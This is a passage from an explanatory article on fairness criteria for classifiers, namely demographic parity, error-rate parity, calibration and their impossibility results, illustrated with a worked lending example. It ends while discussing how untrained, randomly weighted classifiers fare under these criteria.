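# Demographic parity and error-rate parity as fairness criteria, and what an untrained classifier shows about them

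## What demographic parity and error-rate parity measure

Demographic parity and error-rate parity are standards for judging whether a classifier treats groups of people equally. A classifier is a rule that turns facts about a person into a yes or a no, such as approving or refusing a loan. Demographic parity compares groups by how often the answer is yes, and error-rate parity compares them by how often it is wrong. Computer scientists took up demographic parity around 2009 and the error-rate criteria in 2016, mostly with lending, hiring and criminal justice in mind. Psychologists who studied school and employment tests had described criteria similar to both in the 1970s.

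A classifier often meets one standard and fails the other. A bank can make mistakes at the same rate in two groups and still approve a far larger share of one, or approve equal shares of both and make nearly all of its mistakes in one. Even an untrained classifier, whose weights are random numbers, may meet only one of the standards. Which one it fails depends on which error rate is used and on how the facts about each person relate to group and outcome.

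### Classification and its errors

Binary classification predicts which of two outcomes applies to a case, such as whether a loan applicant will repay a bank. The features (X) are what the bank has on file about the applicant, such as income and credit history. The label (Y) is the recorded outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The prediction is written Ŷ, and the bank approves the loan when Ŷ = 1. Many classifiers compute a score (R) from the features, then predict 1 for everyone whose score is above a threshold.

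The group (A) is the protected characteristic used to compare people, such as sex or race. Here it takes the values 0 and 1. Group membership may or may not be among the features. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that leaving it out does little to keep the predictions from reflecting it. A visit to one website may correlate only slightly with being a woman, but a browsing history holds many such clues, and together they can identify a person's gender fairly accurately.

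Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply to the bank, and that 600 of them in group 0 and 300 in group 1 would repay. A group's base rate (p) is the share of its members whose label is positive, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. In both groups, the bank's classifier approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Each applicant falls into one of four cells according to their prediction and label, and these cells make up the confusion matrix.

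| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (approved, would repay) | 540 | 270 |
| False negatives (refused, would repay) | 60 | 30 |
| False positives (approved, would default) | 40 | 70 |
| True negatives (refused, would default) | 360 | 630 |
| All approved | 580 | 340 |

"Positive" only names the value 1, and its meaning for the person varies by field. In the bank's case, a false positive is a person who gets a loan and then defaults, and a false negative is a good borrower whom the bank turns away. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) concerns tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the positive label is reoffending. A false positive there is someone marked as high-risk who would not have reoffended, so the error that harms the person is the false positive rather than the false negative. Some credit models also count default as the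 positive outcome, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this switch often causes confusion.

### Demographic parity

The selection rate (s) is the share of a group that the classifier predicts positive. Demographic parity, which also goes by the names statistical parity and independence, holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". The bank approves 58% of group 0 and 34% of group 1, so it fails demographic parity. The usual measure is the parity gap, the difference between the two selection rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) defines the gap as an absolute value, and zero means parity. Here the gap is 24 percentage points. The two rates can also be compared as a ratio, with group 1 getting loans at 0.59 times the rate of group 0.

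Machine learning papers usually cite *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) for demographic parity. Calders and his colleagues started with training data that had an unwanted dependency between the outcome and a binary attribute. A classifier trained on such data will carry the dependency over into its predictions. They wanted an accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute.

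In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) worded the property differently, saying that the people who receive a given decision should have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. The two wordings are equivalent, so the bank fails this one too. Half of its applicants belong to group 0, but 63% of the 920 people it approves do. Dwork and colleagues also defined statistical parity "up to bias ε", which for a yes-or-no decision means that the parity gap is at most ε. They already considered the criterion inadequate on its own.

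When a classifier thresholds a score, a stronger version of demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. This guarantees equal selection rates at any threshold, but only if the same threshold is used for both groups.

The definition of demographic parity does not use the label. A bank with perfect foresight would approve 600 people from group 0 and 300 from group 1, a parity gap of 30 points, which is wider than the gap of the bank that makes mistakes.

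### The error-rate criteria

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive label whom it predicts to be positive, and its false negative rate is 1 − TPR. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label whom it predicts to be positive. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two fairness criteria using TPR and FPR.

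Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In lending terms, people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The criterion places no condition on people who would default. Equalised odds, also called separation, adds the same condition for them, so that the false positive rates match as well:

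P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equivalently, error-rate parity requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the label. Decisions may still differ between groups, but only to the extent that the labels do. Hardt and colleagues presented this as an advantage over demographic parity, because a perfect classifier always satisfies error-rate parity.

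Overall error parity, or accuracy parity, is cruder. It lumps the two kinds of mistake together and requires that the classifier be wrong about an equal share of each group:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1)

The bank meets all of these. Its true positive rate is 540 out of 600 in group 0 and 270 out of 300 in group 1, or 90% in both. Its false positive rate is 40 out of 400 and 70 out of 700, or 10% in both. It makes 100 mistakes per thousand applicants in each group, so its overall error rate is also 10%. It still has a demographic parity gap of 24 points, because group 0 contains twice as many people who would repay.

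Two other works arrived at error-rate criteria at about the same time as Hardt and colleagues. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) called any difference between groups in misclassification rates "disparate mistreatment". Chouldechova used "error rate balance" for equal false positive and false negative rates. This is the same as equalised odds, since equal false negative rates imply equal true positive rates and vice versa.

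### One name, several criteria

"Error-rate parity" therefore has no single meaning, and anyone who claims that a classifier has it needs to say which rate they mean. Barocas and colleagues use the phrase for equalised odds. Zhao and colleagues write of "equalized error rates" and mean overall error. The difference is easy to miss in the lending example because the bank's false negative and false positive rates are both 10%. Overall error is an average of those two rates, weighted by how many people in the group would repay and how many would default, so here it is 10% whatever the weights. With slightly different numbers, a classifier can meet one criterion but not the other, as the table shows for the same 2,000 applicants. Each cell gives group 0 first and group 1 second.

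| What the bank does | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58% / 34% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Approves 20% of would-be defaulters in both groups | 62% / 41% | 90% / 90% | 20% / 20% | 14% / 17% |
| Approves 30% of would-be defaulters in group 1 only | 58% / 48% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 30% | 10% / 24% |
| Errs only by refusing 100 good borrowers in group 0 and approving 100 bad ones in group 1 | 50% / 40% | 83% / 100% | 0% / 14% | 10% / 10% |
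| Approves everyone | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 40% / 70% |

If a bank starts approving a larger share of defaulters, equally in both groups, it keeps equalised odds but loses overall error parity, because group 1 has more defaulters. If it does this only in group 1, only equal opportunity still holds. The bank that errs in opposite directions in the two groups is perhaps the most awkward case for anyone who reports a single accuracy figure per group. Its accuracy is 90% in each, but all its mistakes in group 0 deny loans to good borrowers, while all its mistakes in group 1 lend to people who will default.

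The bank that approves everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, yet it misclassifies 40% of one group and 70% of the other. A classifier can therefore pass some of these tests without having learned anything. Hardt and colleagues mention constant predictions like this as a trivial way to achieve equalised odds.

Demographic parity and error-rate parity can disagree even when base rates are equal. Zafar and colleagues give a hypothetical example of six pedestrians whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Two of the three men and two of the three women are armed. One classifier stops the two armed men, one armed woman and the unarmed woman. The stop rates are equal, so demographic parity holds, but the false positive rate is 0% for men and 100% for women. Another classifier stops all three men, one armed woman and the unarmed woman. Its false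 positive rate is 100% for both sexes, but it misses half of the armed women and none of the armed men.

For each sex, the remaining classifier stops one armed person and the only unarmed person. It satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and overall error parity, yet it is wrong about four of the six people. These criteria compare one group with another and do not measure how good the predictions are.

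Which error rate matters more depends on whom the mistakes harm. Zafar and colleagues suggest that pretrial decisions might require only equal false positive rates, on the old principle that it is worse to lock up the innocent than to release the guilty. In lending, they would look at false negatives, which are deserving applicants who are denied loans.

### Errors among the approved, and calibration

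Zafar and colleagues list two further error rates, which are calculated among people with the same prediction instead of the same label. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong. Among the people the bank approves, 6.9% of group 0 and 20.6% of group 1 default. Among those it refuses, 14.3% of group 0 and 4.5% of group 1 would have repaid. The bank therefore satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and overall error parity, but not parity in false discovery or false omission rates.

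Those two rates are close kin to calibration within groups, which requires that a given score correspond to the same frequency of positive labels in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every score r

Under calibration, if 70% of the applicants with a certain score repay in group 0, then 70% of those with that score repay in group 1. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the repayment rate, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment. Barocas and colleagues show that renaming the scores turns the looser version into the stricter one. If the bank records only yes or no, calibration requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and that refused applicants do too. This bank's approved applicants repay 93.1% of the time in group 0 and 79.4% in group 1, so its decisions are not calibrated.

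Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score does not ensure equal repayment rates among approved applicants. If the scores above the threshold cluster near it in one group and spread far above it in the other, approved applicants in the two groups will repay at different rates, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in both.

Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration are all conditions of statistical independence. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the group. Equalised odds requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the label, and calibration requires the label to be independent of the group given the score. In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) observe that the best-known fairness notions all take this form. They add that researchers have largely left unexamined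 the choices of what independence means and which groups to be fair to.

### Earlier versions in test fairness

Most of these criteria existed before machine learning researchers took them up. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the decade after the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, when psychologists began to ask whether aptitude tests discriminated against Black applicants. The test score corresponds to the classifier's score, and later success in college or on the job corresponds to the label.

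In 1971 Richard Darlington defined four criteria in terms of correlations, one of which was that the test score should have zero correlation with group membership. This is a looser form of demographic parity, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, which is exactly equal opportunity. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates in 1976, which is equalised odds. They did not recommend it, partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as a mistake, and the bank is a counterexample, since its true positive and true negative rates match across the groups although one group's base rate is double the other's.

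Which group a decision appears to favour can depend on the fairness criterion. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a criterion that never caught on in machine learning: the number of people a test selects, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. The bank approves 580 people in group 0, where 600 would repay, a ratio of 0.97. In group 1 it approves 340, where 300 would repay, a ratio of 1.13. The bank therefore favours group 1 by Thorndike's measure, group 0 by demographic parity, and neither by equalised odds.

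The debate faded after 1976. In 2001, Cole found that the field still had no generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair.

### What each criterion requires of the data

Measuring demographic parity requires only each person's decision and group. An auditor can compute the bank's rates of 58% and 34% on the day of the decisions, without waiting to see who repays. Measuring error-rate parity also requires the label, which can take years to arrive. Chouldechova could calculate error rates for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because the news organisation ProPublica had published two-year outcomes for people scored in 2013 and 2014.

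A bank has a worse problem than delay, because it never sees outcomes for the people it refuses. In group 0, it learns that 40 of its 580 borrowers default, but not that 60 of the 420 people it refused would have repaid. From its loan records alone, the bank can therefore calculate the false discovery rate, but not the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The confusion matrix above is complete only because the example is invented. A real lender would have to estimate the missing labels or grant some loans that its classifier would refuse.

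Even a complete set of labels may not accurately record what one wants to know. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, note that conditioning on the label, as equalised odds does, makes sense only if one treats the recorded label as unbiased. For this reason, Zafar and colleagues consider comparing selection rates most useful when the only available labels are past human decisions of doubtful quality, as often happens in recruiting. Tang and Zhang give the example of a music school whose committee decides which violinists to admit. If the label is the committee's past decision, and the committee undervalued violinists from one group, a classifier that copies the committee perfectly has an error rate of zero in both groups.

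## How selection rates, error rates and base rates constrain one another

A bank cannot set its selection rates and its error rates independently. The share of a group that it approves depends on what fraction of the group would repay, and on how often the bank approves people who would repay and people who would default. When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity therefore conflicts with equalised odds and limits how accurate a classifier can be.

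### The selection-rate identity

A share p of a group would repay, and the classifier approves a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − p would default, and it approves a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two kinds of approval gives the selection rate:

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

With the bank's base rates of 60% and 30%, TPR of 90% and FPR of 10%, the selection rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 in group 0 and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 in group 1. The equation holds for any classifier, however accurate, because everyone selected is either a true positive or a false positive.

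Under equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, subtract one group's equation from the other's to get the parity gap:

s₀ − s₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

For the bank, the gap in selection rates is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Demographic parity requires this product to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is uninformative, because it approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Approving everyone makes the two rates equal, as does tossing a coin for each applicant. An untrained classifier does so only if its arbitrary function of the features happens to be unrelated to repayment within each group.

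For a perfect classifier, TPR − FPR is 1, so its parity gap equals the whole base-rate difference, here 30 points. Zhao and colleagues point out that no classifier with equalised odds can have a wider gap. As long as the bank keeps equalised odds, better predictions move its parity gap closer to that maximum. If the bank raised its TPR to 95% and cut its FPR to 5%, the gap would grow from 24 to 27 points.

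*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) plots the conflict with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. If the bank must approve 58% of each group, the combinations of FPR and TPR that achieve this form a downward-sloping line for each group. Group 1's line is steeper because it has more would-be defaulters, so approving one more percentage point of them adds more people, and the bank must turn away more good borrowers to compensate. The two lines cross only where FPR and TPR are both 58%. At any other point on the lines, at least one of the two rates differs between the groups.

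A bank might settle for approximate versions of both criteria. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the identity to classifiers whose TPR and FPR differ between groups:

s₀ − s₁ = p₀ × (TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − p₀) × (FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

From this they derive a limit on how informative the classifier can be. In each group, the difference between TPR and FPR is at most

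(parity gap + error-rate gap) / (difference in base rates)

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences between the groups in TPR and in FPR. If the bank keeps both gaps within 5 points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 33 points, compared with 80 now. The limit is loose when base rates are close, and tight when they are far apart.

Discarding some of a classifier's predictions moves it towards this limit. Suppose the bank refuses a random half of its applicants and uses its classifier for the rest. Its TPR falls to 45% and its FPR to 5% in both groups, so equalised odds still holds. The selection rates become 29% and 17%, which halves the parity gap to 12 points, but the difference between TPR and FPR also halves.

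### Demographic parity with one equal error rate

Equal opportunity is easier to combine with demographic parity because it does not constrain the FPR. Suppose the bank keeps its TPR at 90% in both groups and approves 58% of each. Nothing changes in group 0. In group 1, the bank needs 580 approvals. Of these, 270 go to good borrowers, so the other 310 must go to some of the 700 people who will default. This raises the group's FPR from 10% to about 44%.

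The identity gives the size of this effect in general. If both groups have the same selection rate and the same TPR, then

FPR₁ − FPR₀ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR₀) / (1 − p₁)

The better the classifier separates good from bad borrowers in group 0, the further apart the two groups' false positive rates must be. Even a bank with perfect foresight, which could approve all 600 good borrowers in group 0 and none of the bad ones, would face this problem. To approve the same number in group 1, it would have to approve all 300 good borrowers and 300 people it knew would default.

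The bank could also keep the FPR equal and let the TPR vary, but then it could not approve 58% of both groups. With an FPR of 10%, it would approve only 37% of group 1 even if it approved every good borrower there. It could instead lower group 0's selection rate to group 1's 34%, but its TPR in group 0 would then fall to 50%, compared with 90% in group 1.

An auditor cannot infer equal error rates from equal selection rates, or the reverse. In a mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers would repay. A classifier that selects 30% of each group, and 70% of those who would repay in each group, has a false positive rate of 10% among experienced workers and 26% among young workers.

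### The gap in overall error

The overall error rate has the same form, with the false negative rate (FNR) in place of the TPR:

overall error = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalised odds, subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

error₀ − error₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × (FNR − FPR)

Zhao and colleagues conclude that when two groups have different base rates, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds has the same overall error rate in both exactly when its FNR equals its FPR. The bank meets this condition because both rates are 10%. If it approved 20% of would-be defaulters in both groups, its FPR would be 20% and the groups' overall error rates would differ by 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.03, or 3 percentage points.

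The condition requires only that the two error rates be equal. A classifier that misclassifies 40% of good borrowers and 40% of bad borrowers in each group also has the same overall error in both groups, whatever their base rates. Approving everyone gives an FNR of 0% and an FPR of 100%, so the groups' overall errors differ by the full 30-point gap in their base rates.

### The least error that demographic parity allows

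Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any classifier with demographic parity:

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In the lending example, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them must be 15% or more.

If a bank approves more or fewer people than would repay, it must make some mistakes. If 600 of a group's 1,000 applicants would repay and the bank approves 450, it must refuse at least 150 good borrowers. If only 300 would repay, at least 150 of the 450 approvals go to people who will default. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the distances from that shared rate add up to at least 30 percentage points,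 so the two groups' error rates do too.

If the bank knew who would default, it could reach the bound exactly by approving 450 good borrowers in group 0, and all 300 good borrowers plus 150 defaulters in group 1. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 45% and an error rate of 15%. Approving 58% of both groups while keeping the TPR at 90% is much worse, with error rates of 10% in group 0 and 34% in group 1.

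The bound applies to every algorithm and every set of features, but it does not always matter in practice. A bank that already misclassifies 20% of each group has errors summing to 40%, so the bound does not show that parity would make it less accurate. Zhao and Gordon also note that the bound counts the two groups equally, regardless of their size, so the error rate can be low for the whole population but high in a minority. If one applicant in twenty belongs to group 1, and the bank predicts perfectly in group 0 and approves 60% of both groups, at least 30% of its decisions in group 1 are wrong. This could add as little as 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

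Approximate parity lowers the bound. Zhao and colleagues show that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the parity gap. If base rates differ by 30 points, a 10-point parity gap reduces the minimum sum to 20%, and a 30-point gap removes the minimum, so a perfect classifier is possible.

### Predictive value and calibration

A further conflict involves the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay. It equals one minus the false discovery rate, and predictive parity means that it is the same in both groups. Out of a whole group, the bank approves a share p × TPR who repay and a share (1 − p) × FPR who default. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among the approved is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging gives an identity published by Chouldechova:

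FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the FPR must be proportional to p / (1 − p), which is 1.5 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1. Suppose the bank keeps its TPR at 90% in both groups but wants approved applicants in group 1 to repay at the same 93.1% rate as those in group 0. It can then approve only 20 would-be defaulters in group 1, instead of 70. The FPR in group 1 falls to 2.9%, compared with 10% in group 0, and the parity gap widens to 29 points.

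When base rates differ between groups, a classifier generally cannot have equal PPV, FNR and FPR across them. Chouldechova used this to explain the unequal error rates of COMPAS. The only useful exception is a classifier with no false positives, which has a PPV of 100% in both groups. Calibration of yes-or-no decisions also requires refused applicants to be equally likely to have qualified in each group, so with unequal base rates only a perfect classifier can satisfy both calibration and equalised odds.

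Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They used the strict form of calibration, in which scores equal repayment rates. In place of equalised odds, they required people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who would default. Call these averages y and x. Under strict calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay, so

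(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

This gives 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 for group 0 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for group 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would default must get a score of 0 and everyone who would repay must get a score of 1.

Strict calibration also makes a group's average score equal its base rate. The averages here are 0.6 and 0.3, so a calibrated score, even one that predicts perfectly, cannot satisfy the stronger version of demographic parity, which requires the same score distribution in both groups. Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates are unequal, an informative but imperfect score cannot satisfy more than one of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration.

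For yes-or-no decisions made by thresholding a score, there is a loophole. Garg and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, orange and blue. With the scores relabelled so that they equal the repayment rates, the groups look like this:

| Score | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 people, 16 repay | 40 people, 16 repay |
| 0.50 | 20 people, 10 repay | 40 people, 20 repay |
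| 0.75 | 40 people, 30 repay | 20 people, 15 repay |

The two groups have base rates of 56% and 51%, and the score is calibrated. A threshold of 0.49 selects 60 people from each group, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity. A threshold of 0.55 selects 40 from one group and 20 from the other.

Such coincidences are probably rare. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, studied calibrated scores where the ratio of one group's members to the other's rises with the score. The orange and blue groups do not fit this pattern. Orange applicants are half as common as blue ones at a score of 0.50, but twice as common at 0.75. Camp found that COMPAS scores fit it, and cites evidence that models of loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions do too. When the pattern holds and the base rates differ, any shared threshold that selects some but not all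 of each group gives the group with the higher base rate a higher selection rate, TPR and FPR. Such a threshold therefore violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a threshold of 0.5, the PPVs are fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%. The false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. These figures imply selection rates of about 49% and 21%, so the parity gap is about 28 points, larger than the 20-point difference in base rates. Under equalised odds, the gap could not have exceeded that difference.

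### Which criteria can hold together

Most of these results rule out combinations of criteria, but *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) identifies which combinations are possible. It considers seven criteria for yes-or-no classifiers: demographic parity, equal TPR, equal FPR, equal PPV, equal false omission rates, equal overall error, and "treatment equality" (an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives). It counts a combination as possible only if the criteria can hold together over a range of unequal base rates and every cell of the confusion matrices still has some room to vary. For example, it counts the combination of demographic parity, equal TPR and equal overall error as impossible because, under unequal base rates, all three can hold only if the TPR is exactly 50%.

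Any two of the seven criteria are compatible, but only five of the 35 possible triples are, and no set of four is. This leaves 12 maximal sets (five triples and seven pairs), to which no other criterion on the list can be added. Demographic parity belongs to one of the triples and four of the pairs. The table shows what each of these would require of the bank when the base rates are 60% and 30%.

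| Combined with demographic parity | What it requires in the lending example |
|---|---|
| Equal TPR and equal FPR | Decisions are unrelated to repayment within each group |
| Equal PPV | The TPR in group 0 is half that in group 1, so at most 50% |
| Equal false omission rates | The FPR in group 1 is at least 43% |
| Equal overall error | The error rate is at least 15% in each group |
| Treatment equality | The bank approves more than 60% or less than 30% of each group |

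Only an uninformative classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. Defrance and De Bie note that Barocas and his colleagues call this combination impossible in their textbook because they require predictions to be related to the label. Under that requirement, demographic parity can be paired with any one of the other six criteria but never with two.

Of the seven maximal sets without demographic parity, the bank satisfies the one made up of equal TPR, equal FPR and equal overall error. The other three triples are equal TPR, equal PPV and treatment equality; equal FPR, equal false omission rates and treatment equality; and equal PPV, equal false omission rates and equal overall error. The last three sets are pairs: equal TPR with equal false omission rates, equal FPR with equal PPV, and equal overall error with treatment equality. A perfect classifier satisfies every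 criterion except demographic parity, if we ignore that treatment equality is undefined when there are no errors.

Defrance and De Bie also considered a looser form of parity, under which the lower selection rate must be at least a set percentage of the higher one. An informative classifier can satisfy this together with equalised odds, but it may still have to make many errors. If the bank kept its TPR at 90% and group 1's selection rate at no less than 80% of group 0's, it would have to approve about 43% of would-be defaulters in both groups.

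## When an untrained classifier meets one criterion and fails the other

An untrained classifier's weights have nothing to do with repayment, but this does not guarantee that it is equally wrong about every group. No one appears to have published the argument that it does, but the identities above and a few published theorems are enough to work out when the conclusion holds. If half of each group would repay and the features give no further information about who will, the overall error rate is the same for every group, even if the classifier approves one group more often. However, its true and false positive rates then differ between the groups by exactly as much as its selection rates do. An untrained classifier can satisfy equalised odds without demographic parity, but only features of a special kind guarantee this. The parity gap is then usually small, and training widens it.

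### Random decisions and random weights

A bank that decides by tossing the same weighted coin for every applicant satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, because its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Bargh and colleagues call any classifier for which these two rates are equal a "random classifier".

With real applicants, a coin gives only approximately equal selection rates. If 1,000 people apply from each group, the two rates will typically differ by a percentage point or two.

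A constant classifier approves everyone or refuses everyone, like a coin that always lands on the same side. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) call both coins and constants "trivial" predictors, because their output ignores the features and the group, and note that the most accurate trivial predictor is always a constant. In the lending example, 900 of the 2,000 applicants would repay, so a bank that refuses everyone is right 55% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any coin can reach.

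A trained classifier does not always beat this benchmark if it must also satisfy equal opportunity. In an example from Pinzón and colleagues, half of the population belongs to each group, and there is one yes-or-no feature besides the group. In lending terms, suppose the feature is whether the applicant has a savings account:

| | Share of the group | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, no savings account | 75% | 45% |
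| Group 0, savings account | 25% | 75% |
| Group 1, no savings account | 50% | 75% |
| Group 1, savings account | 50% | 80% |

The most accurate classifier refuses only the people in group 0 who have no savings account. It is right 69% of the time, but its true positive rate is 36% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. A classifier that approves everyone is right 65% of the time, and no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity does better. Pinzón and colleagues show that this can happen only when the features don't fully determine the label. On this data, an auditor who finds equal opportunity and 65% accuracy cannot tell whether the bank trained its classifier or approved everyone.

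Unlike a coin, an untrained classifier always gives the same answer for two people with identical features, because its weights are drawn at random once and then stay fixed from one applicant to the next. The weights might happen to raise the score for a long credit history and lower it for a recent change of address. If group 0 has more people with long credit histories, the classifier will tend to approve more of group 0. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2024) studies untrained neural networks by fixing one draw of the weights, passing a whole dataset through the network, and recording what share of it lands in each class.

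Random weights are therefore not enough to make a classifier a "random classifier" in Bargh and colleagues' sense. Its TPR and FPR depend on the features, so they may differ from each other, and either may differ between the two groups.

### Features unrelated to repayment within each group

Suppose that 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live north of a river, and that the bank knows only which side each applicant lives on. In each group, half of the northerners and half of the southerners would repay. The bank's untrained classifier has two random numbers, a weight w and an offset b. It approves northerners if b + w is positive and southerners if b − w is positive.

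If the weight and the offset come from the same bell curve centred on zero, the offset is larger than the weight, ignoring signs, in half of all draws, and the classifier then makes the same decision for everyone. It approves only northerners in a quarter of draws and only southerners in another quarter. When it approves only northerners, the results for 1,000 people from each group are as follows.

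| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 100 |
| Refused, would repay | 100 | 400 |
| Approved, would default | 400 | 100 |
| Refused, would default | 100 | 400 |
| All approved | 800 | 200 |
| All mistakes | 500 | 500 |

The classifier is wrong about exactly half of each group, so it satisfies overall error parity, but its demographic parity gap is 60 points. This is the strongest case for the claim that an untrained model can look fair on errors while failing demographic parity. However, the classifier also fails equal opportunity by the same 60 points, because a good borrower has an 80% chance of a loan in group 0 and a 20% chance in group 1. The false positive rates are also 80% and 20%.

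The error rates match the selection rates because address is unrelated to repayment within each group. Any rule based on address therefore approves the same share of good and bad borrowers in a group, so that group's TPR, FPR and selection rate s are equal. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds then all require only that s be the same in both groups, so a classifier that is uninformative within each group meets all of them or none.

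Overall error follows a different formula. An uninformative classifier wrongly refuses a share p(1 − s) of a group and wrongly approves a share (1 − p)s, which add up to

overall error = 1/2 − (1 − 2p)(1 − 2s) / 2

If p is 50%, the second term is zero and the error is 50% at any selection rate. Approving one more person corrects a mistake if that person would repay and adds one if they would not. At this base rate the two outcomes are equally likely, so on average approvals don't change the error.

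The formula also gives the opposite case, in which a classifier has demographic parity but unequal overall error rates. For example, a coin that comes up yes 30% of the time has the same selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in two groups with base rates of 60% and 20%. But it misclassifies 54% of the first group and 38% of the second. When base rates differ, a coin has the same overall error rate in both groups only if it comes up yes half the time, because 1 − 2s is then zero.

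When base rates differ, an uninformative classifier that fails demographic parity can have the same overall error rate in both groups, but only by coincidence. The error rates are equal only if (1 − 2p)(1 − 2s) is the same in both groups, where p is a group's base rate and s is its approval rate. With the original base rates of 60% and 30%, a classifier that approves 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 is wrong about 46% of each. If it approves 80% and 20%, it is wrong about 44% and 38%.

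A classifier can be uninformative within each group and still predict better than a constant prediction does. When the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%, approving only northerners is correct for 59% of applicants, compared with 55% for refusing everyone. This advantage comes entirely from using address as a stand-in for group. The opposite draw, which approves only southerners, is correct for 41%.

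The size of the parity gap depends on how much the features reveal about group. In *Homework 2*, a problem set for a university course on trustworthy machine learning, Zhao (2023) asks students to prove that any classifier with a parity gap can be used to guess group membership. The guess's error rates in the two groups add up to at most one minus the gap. In the river example, one can guess that everyone the bank approves belongs to group 0 and everyone it refuses belongs to group 1. This guess is wrong for 20% of each group, so the two error rates add up to 40%, which is 100% minus the 60-point gap. If the features barely distinguish the groups, no draw of weights can produce a wide gap.

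### Features that depend on group only through the label

In the river example, address depends on group but not on repayment. Suppose instead that the features depend on repayment, and on group only because the groups repay at different rates. Then good borrowers have the same mix of incomes, credit histories and addresses in both groups, and the same is true of bad borrowers.

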